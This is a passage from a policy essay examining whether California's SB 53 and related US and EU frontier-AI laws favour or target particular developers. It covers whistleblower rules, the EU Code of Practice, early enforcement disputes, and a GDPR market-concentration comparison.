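A legislator with no interest in Anthropic or xAI would also have wanted xAI to do that work, so the difference in cost is little evidence of targeting. It would be more suspicious if SB 53 had required something specific to Anthropic's documents, such as its names for risk levels, when a rival's system worked just as well. The law instead lets each developer write its own framework.

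The whistleblower provisions can also look aimed at one company. In May 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it. Tran says the controversy helped build support for legal protection, and SB 53 now forbids developers from using contracts to silence whistleblowers. Legislators often learn about a problem from the company that caused it. OpenAI's conduct was part of the reason for this rule, but the rule applies to every frontier developer and does not punish anyone for what happened in 2024.

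European rules further narrow the gap between companies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that follow that chapter already write a safety framework and report serious incidents, so SB 53 adds less to their costs. By this measure, Meta had the most new work to do, partly because it chose not to sign the Code.

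Tran also lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that lobbied against SB 53, though OpenAI denied opposing it. Yet some opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the former White House adviser Dean Ball. Casado's firm invests in start-ups that would suffer if the law protected the largest developers, so his approval is better evidence against favouritism than Anthropic's assurances.

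### Enforcement so far

A neutral law can still hurt one company if officials enforce it selectively, but these laws have had little time to produce a pattern of enforcement. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force by December 2026, and Greenberg Traurig notes that many of the main duties in Illinois, including the safety framework, don't begin until 2028.

In February 2026, OpenAI became the first company to be prominently accused of violating SB 53. The Midas Project, one of the watchdogs that OpenAI had subpoenaed, said the company had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The dispute suggests that SB 53 can burden even companies with good practices. The law holds large developers to what they publish, so a company that makes detailed promises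 gives its critics more to check.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws. Eight states suing the company had also asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Such an order would cost OpenAI far more than the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A state that wanted to hurt a particular developer would find older, broader laws more useful than the new laws on frontier AI.

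The EU can impose a much larger penalty, fining the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, so selective enforcement would matter much more in Europe than in California.

### How a privacy law helped the largest firms

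Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with personal data, shows how a law can help large companies without having been written for them. Officials began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. To study its effects, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 of the world's leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring their audiences (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023).

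In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors and drop smaller ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase occurred among vendors that used personal data, and it came from growth in the relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook.

A vendor's market share can rise while it loses customers. Suppose 60 websites use a large vendor and 40 use a small one. If the large vendor loses 3 and the small one loses 12, total use falls by 15 per cent, from 100 to 85. The large vendor now has 57 of the 85, so its share rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

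The law could have had this effect without a conspiracy, because it made sharing visitors' data riskier and a cautious website might have trusted a well-known vendor more than an obscure one. European regulators were not trying to help Google. France's data protection authority fined it €50 million under the same law in January 2019. A critic could therefore have concluded that the GDPR favoured Google or that it targeted Google, depending on whether they looked only at market shares or only at the fine.

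The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped after the first week would have exaggerated the law's benefit to large firms, and early studies of SB 53 could do the same.

The GDPR is an imperfect comparison for frontier AI laws because it applied to organisations of every size, whereas the American laws exempt smaller developers from their heavier duties. But if banks and hospitals came to prefer models that had passed an Illinois audit, an exempt start-up might have to buy one anyway or lose those customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would then gain from the rule, even though legislators had softened it to protect start-ups.
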